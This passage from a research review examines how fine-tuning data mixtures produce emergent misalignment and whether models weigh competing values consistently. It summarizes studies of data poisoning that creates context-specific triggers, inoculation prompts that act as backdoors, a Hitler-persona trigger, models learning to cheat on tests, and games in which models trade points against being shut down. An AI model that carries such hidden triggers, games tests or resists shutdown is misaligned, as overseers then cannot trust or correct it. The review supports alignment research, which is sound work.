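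The original experiment and its controls match the persona selection column best. Evidence from inside models also supports persona selection. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web pages most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after training on stories with contrasting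 characters, an assistant behaved like the character that more closely resembled an assistant.

### Effects that depend on the context

The last row of the table describes ordinary practice, because developers mix flawed data with a lot of good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

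They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Such a model does not rank outcomes the same way in both formats, although its harmful answers may come from playing a role rather than pursuing a goal.

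The toy model of shared components can produce this pattern without any characters. Suppose coding prompts use a shared part and a coding part, and conversation uses the shared part and a conversation part. Training pushes the output to 1 on code and to 0 in conversation. Gradient descent from zero ends with 1/3 in the shared part, 2/3 in the coding part and −1/3 in the conversation part. Ordinary conversation has an output of 0, but a conversational question in a coding format uses all three parts and has an output of 2/3. Training on the good data here cancels the shared tendency in conversation without removing it.

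Some misalignment can also remain after further training on good data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. But after Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format, about ten times as often as on standard questions. The effect is small, but testing only with standard questions would have missed most of it.

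Inoculation prompts can also become triggers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned a class. In GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%. Another experiment's training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this to 1% or less, but repeating the instruction during testing raised it to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behavior at substantial rates. That is hard to explain in terms of a character, since a person would have less reason to play Hitler after such an instruction.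 The model may have responded to the similar wording.

*Countdown-Code* provides the clearest support for the separate-contexts view. Two models learned to cheat almost every time when their prompts contained a sentence hinting that the test would pass, and they almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed that sentence. By contrast, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned an appropriate behavior in one context and carried it into another where it was harmful, apparently because the original model represented the two kinds of prompt similarly.

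### Is this ordinary transfer?

Defenders of multi-task theory could reply that all of these results are cases of transfer. If developers add a task that scores honesty in conversation, they will see the damage in the table and can then give that task a weight or set a minimum score for it.

Two studies suggest that the spread of misalignment depends on how a prompt resembles the training data. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer questions received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of models and data. They grouped similar questions and reported only the layer with the strongest correlation in each network, which probably inflated the result. Training data written as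 code also caused about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same kind of task than to prompts on the same subject.

When Li and colleagues instead told models to act evil, harm had no consistent relationship with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona. This is evidence against the simplest version of persona selection, but not against a version in which the Assistant's character varies with context.

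The second study, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicts rates of bad behavior. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate in another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, a rate of 50% in training implies 16% in the other domain, and a rate of 84% implies 31%. For models trained on unsafe medical advice, one such line explained 97% of the variation in transformed rates of unsafe do-it-yourself advice across five models. Changing the learning rate or regularization mostly moved models along the line. Training only the last three layers made it flatter, so the models could learn the unsafe medical advice with less of it spreading.

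These methods work only after someone has chosen what to measure. Mukherjee and colleagues need tests of earlier models in both domains to find α and β. Their predictions of unsafe advice for a model left out of that calculation explained a median of 67% of the variation. Li and colleagues' distance measure predicts where harmful answers will appear, but they had already decided to score harmfulness and had selected questions that allowed a harmful answer. When they paraphrased a question or added random tokens, distance also failed to predict how the answers changed. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers did better, but finding it requires training those models first.

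Once someone notices a difference in conduct between two models, it can be added to the table as another objective. So it is always true that some objective would have revealed the problem, but knowing this does not help anyone find that objective before training. Comparing gradients beforehand, as multi-task researchers often do when deciding which tasks to combine, may not reveal the problem either. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the relationship between the gradients of insecure-code examples and those of broadly harmful outputs appeared only after a model had become misaligned.

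Persona selection suggests testing what else someone who gave the trained answers would be likely to do, but its predictions can fail. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended this idea even when challenged, so cheating should have become weaker evidence of malice. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical positions did steer the model toward those positions, so it may be easier to create a new association than to replace an old one. Anthropic summarizes the theory in *The persona selection model* and is confident that it explains an important part of current behavior, but not that it is complete or will still hold as post-training grows.

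## Do trained models weigh competing values consistently?

If mixed training gives a model a unified goal, the model should trade one value for another at the same rate across contexts and wordings. Researchers test this by having models make choices, using methods that economists and psychologists developed to study people.

### From choices to utilities

In a forced choice, the researcher describes two outcomes and tells the model to answer only "A" or "B". Some models favor one position regardless of content, so the researcher also reverses the order and repeats each version several times. The share of answers that pick outcome x over outcome y estimates P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model prefers x.

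A random-utility model then looks for scores that explain all of these probabilities. In the Thurstonian version, the utility of outcome o varies from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 1/2 for each outcome, the model picks x 84% of the time. Researchers fit the scores to some pairs of outcomes and check how well they predict choices between the others.

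Cyclic preferences do not fit this formula. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak, a kayak over a parrot and a parrot over a horse, each 80% of the time. Each preferred option would need a higher mean than the one it beat, so the horse would need a higher mean than itself, which is impossible. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers produce cycles in a quarter of all triples.

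An absence of cycles does not imply a constant exchange rate. An agent that ranks outcomes by the lower of two scores never has cyclic preferences, but how much it will give up of one score for the other depends on which is lower. To estimate exchange rates, researchers vary the amount N of each good X and fit a curve such as

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Suppose a is 1 for two goods, while b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one unit of the first good is worth ten of the second, and ten units are worth a hundred. If the two goods have different values of a, the exchange rate depends on the amount.

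### Evidence for coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied this method to 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models with higher MMLU scores expressed more confident preferences, and a fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The probability of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

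The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as Harsanyi's axioms require. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the exchange rates fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and that the model's own well-being counted for more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the results depended on how the questions were presented by translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabeling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated, but the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

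The wide range of outcomes makes both results easier to get. Most models will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak in any language, so utilities can correlate strongly across languages even if the rankings of similarly valued outcomes change. Cycles are also less likely when the outcomes in a triple differ greatly in value. The results are therefore good evidence that large models have a stable overall ranking, but weaker evidence that they have stable exchange rates between values of similar importance.

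### When the format changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

This result could mean that GPT-4o is nearly indifferent and that a forced choice turns a slight leaning into an apparent value. It could also mean that the model has learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer, while its leaning still affects decisions that have no neutral option. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not re-estimate the ten-to-one exchange rate. Still, their experiment shows that the forced-choice result alone can't establish that the model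 would knowingly sacrifice ten people for one.

They found similar instability in five models' answers to 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its full text, often changed answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. The largest change in ratings came from asking the models to explain their reasoning first.

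The effect of a neutral option also depends on where researchers offer it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' stated preferences, taken from abstract questions about values, with their revealed preferences, inferred from choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed weak preferences and made stated and revealed preferences agree much better. When neutral answers were also allowed in the scenarios, many models consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Reminding a model of its stated ranking of 16 values did not reliably make its choices follow that ranking.

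### Small improvements that reverse a choice

A more demanding test changes an outcome slightly and checks whether the model's choice changes in the right direction. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, expanded each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model should prefer the fifth version to a given statement at least as often as it prefers the fourth.

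Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladders had win rates that never fell from one step to the next. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the more desirable version 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which was better. Across three models of one family, larger size did not reliably help.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
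| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for outcomes about lives and species but only 39% for personal freedom. A model's trade-offs may therefore be stable for some values but not others.

A model that ignores the differences between steps gets a perfect score on this measure, because its win rate stays flat and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average win rate changed little along the ladders, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity. The measure can also be too harsh, since one small dip counts as a failure. By a more forgiving measure, a curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. So the models' preferences mostly moved in the right direction, but not reliably enough to give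 precise exchange rates.

### Choices with consequences

Most of these questions concern imaginary outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' general principles with their decisions in concrete but still hypothetical scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead told 20 models to choose a task and then do it. The models chose between questions to answer in one experiment and between pieces of professional work in another.

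More capable models had fewer cycles among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. Each comparison presented the options in only one randomly chosen order, so a strong habit of picking the first option could produce cycles. After the researchers excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional work, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 13 models. More capable models have since replaced the newest ones tested, which were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

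Several preferences do not look like sums of training rewards. Nearly all the models preferred abstract, reflective questions to practical ones. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and most chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work. They did not test base models, which have had only pretraining, so they could not tell when these preferences appeared.

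Even a stable preference for some tasks over others does not show how much of one value a model would give up for another. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. Eight models played games in which earning the most points carried a penalty, such as being shut down, and the researchers varied the severity of the penalty. Choices depended significantly on severity in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. The fitted switching point, where the model would start giving up points, fell within the range tested in only 15 of these 23.

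*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' beliefs and utilities together and finds that their decisions fall short of maximizing expected utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that offering models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work had no reliable effect on their performance. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without working harder to get the ones it ranks highest.

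### Dilemmas that divide models

Developers use model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, to produce training signals. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases these documents leave unresolved by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a simple, confident statement, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

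Twelve models answered each request, and a judging model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger standard deviation as their measure of disagreement. For example, if six models score 5 and six score 2, the disagreement is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests caused substantial disagreement among most of the models.

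Disagreement between models often pointed to problems in the specification. Three judging models found that all five OpenAI models failed to clearly comply with OpenAI's own specification on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, compared with 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Some principles conflicted directly, such as assuming good intentions and withholding potentially dangerous information. The percentages are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, but their disagreement also suggests that the rules are ambiguous.

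The study measured differences between models, not inconsistency within one. Two models could each have stable exchange rates and still disagree. But the results do show that training models toward the same written principles does not ensure that they make the same trade-offs. The results also qualify another finding by Mazeika and colleagues, that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, because models can agree on how to rank very different outcomes and still disagree on close dilemmas.

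### Systematic and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

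Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more erratic when models reasoned longer or took more actions, across multiple-choice science questions, software repair and safety tests. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones, although average accuracy was similar. Ajayi and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made choices more consistent. This is compatible with the results from Hägele and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly less erratic in most models, while attempts that happened to run long were much more erratic.

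In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the erratic share of errors stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

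A reliable model can have a high erratic share, because the share is the fraction of the model's error that comes from variance, however small that error is. In the coding measure, each unit test counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes a test with probability a, the error is 1 − a, the squared bias is (1 − a)² and the variance is a(1 − a). Dividing the variance by the error gives an erratic share of a, so a model that passes a test 90% of the time has an erratic share of 90% on that test.

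Most of these tasks also have a correct answer, unlike a choice between two legitimate values. A model with a single ranking of outcomes could act on it erratically, and a model with a different fixed habit for each context could make very systematic errors. The study is therefore better evidence about how reliably models act than about whether they have a unified goal.

### Comparing mixtures

Even perfectly consistent exchange rates between values would not show that reward signals had merged. A model could have learned these rates from pretraining text, or, under the persona selection model, they could belong to the character that post-training refines. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the utilities of different models converge because their pretraining data overlaps.

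In a better test, researchers would train copies of one base model on different mixtures of the same signals, with several runs for each mixture. They would then measure exchange rates between values on dilemmas absent from training, in several contexts, with the options in both orders, and with and without a neutral answer. For example, they could measure how many points of helpfulness a model gives up for one point of safety, first with equal training weights and then with three times the weight on safety. The table shows hypothetical results.

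| Explanation | Medical dilemmas | Software dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trade-off | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| The rewards merge into one objective | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| Each context has its own habit | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 |

The rate need not triple exactly, because a reward's influence depends on much more than its weight. It matters more whether the rate changes by the same factor in both contexts. A change in character could also produce the second row, since extra safety training might make the Assistant more cautious everywhere. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the rewards the same and changing only the instructions during training, as in inoculation prompting. If the exchange rates changed, the rewards alone could not have determined them.

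Several studies use parts of this design. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training separate copies of several base models on 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. This isolates the effect of each value but not the effect of mixing them. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that one set of demonstrations made a base model more neutral on political topics, another made the same model more supportive, and later preference training changed little. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares two starting models, two sets of feedback and two algorithms. The starting model and its pretraining data had a more lasting effect on trade-offs than the feedback did.

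*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full comparison. The researchers trained three base models on survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied the share of examples that followed one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each model learned from demonstrations alone, or from demonstrations followed by direct preference optimization, GRPO or both.

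The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would give Democratic answers more than 70% of the time. Answers to questions absent from training also moved toward the majority, but less, and mainly as one party's share of the training data varied between 30% and 70%.

Training methods that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least. This is unexpected because, in the earlier calculation for conflicting signals on one prompt, training on demonstrations reproduced the weights, while training on rewards pushed the model toward a single answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO stalls when a model's sampled answers are nearly all the same. A stalled run would not reach the optimum that the calculation assumed.

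The result depended on the training methods as well as the final mixture. A second round of demonstrations, in a roughly balanced mixture, could bring any of the models back to balance. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left the models close to their earlier preferences, and after some training sequences with GRPO, no final mixture could restore balance.

Models with similar final preferences could also differ in how easily those preferences changed. Some models favored Democratic answers after two stages of training but had been neutral or favored Republican answers after the first. Instructing them to choose the Republican answer changed 39% of the Democratic answers in models that had been neutral, but only 2% in models that had favored Republicans. Shrinking the parameter change from the last stage had the opposite pattern, changing 13% in the previously neutral models and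 59% in the previously Republican ones. A questionnaire given only at the end of training would not have revealed this difference.

The preferences also spread through distillation. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the original models' answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. In every combination they tested, when two original models had opposite leanings, the smaller models trained on their answers differed in the same direction, even though the distillation data contained no opinion questions.

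This is evidence that a mixture can shape a model's preferences beyond the questions it covers. It does not show that the model trades different values off at a consistent rate, because the experiment measured which group's answers the model favored, not how much of one value it would give up for another. Both sides of each mixture were also answers to the same kind of question, so the experiment did not test whether signals as different as a preference score and a unit-test result merge.
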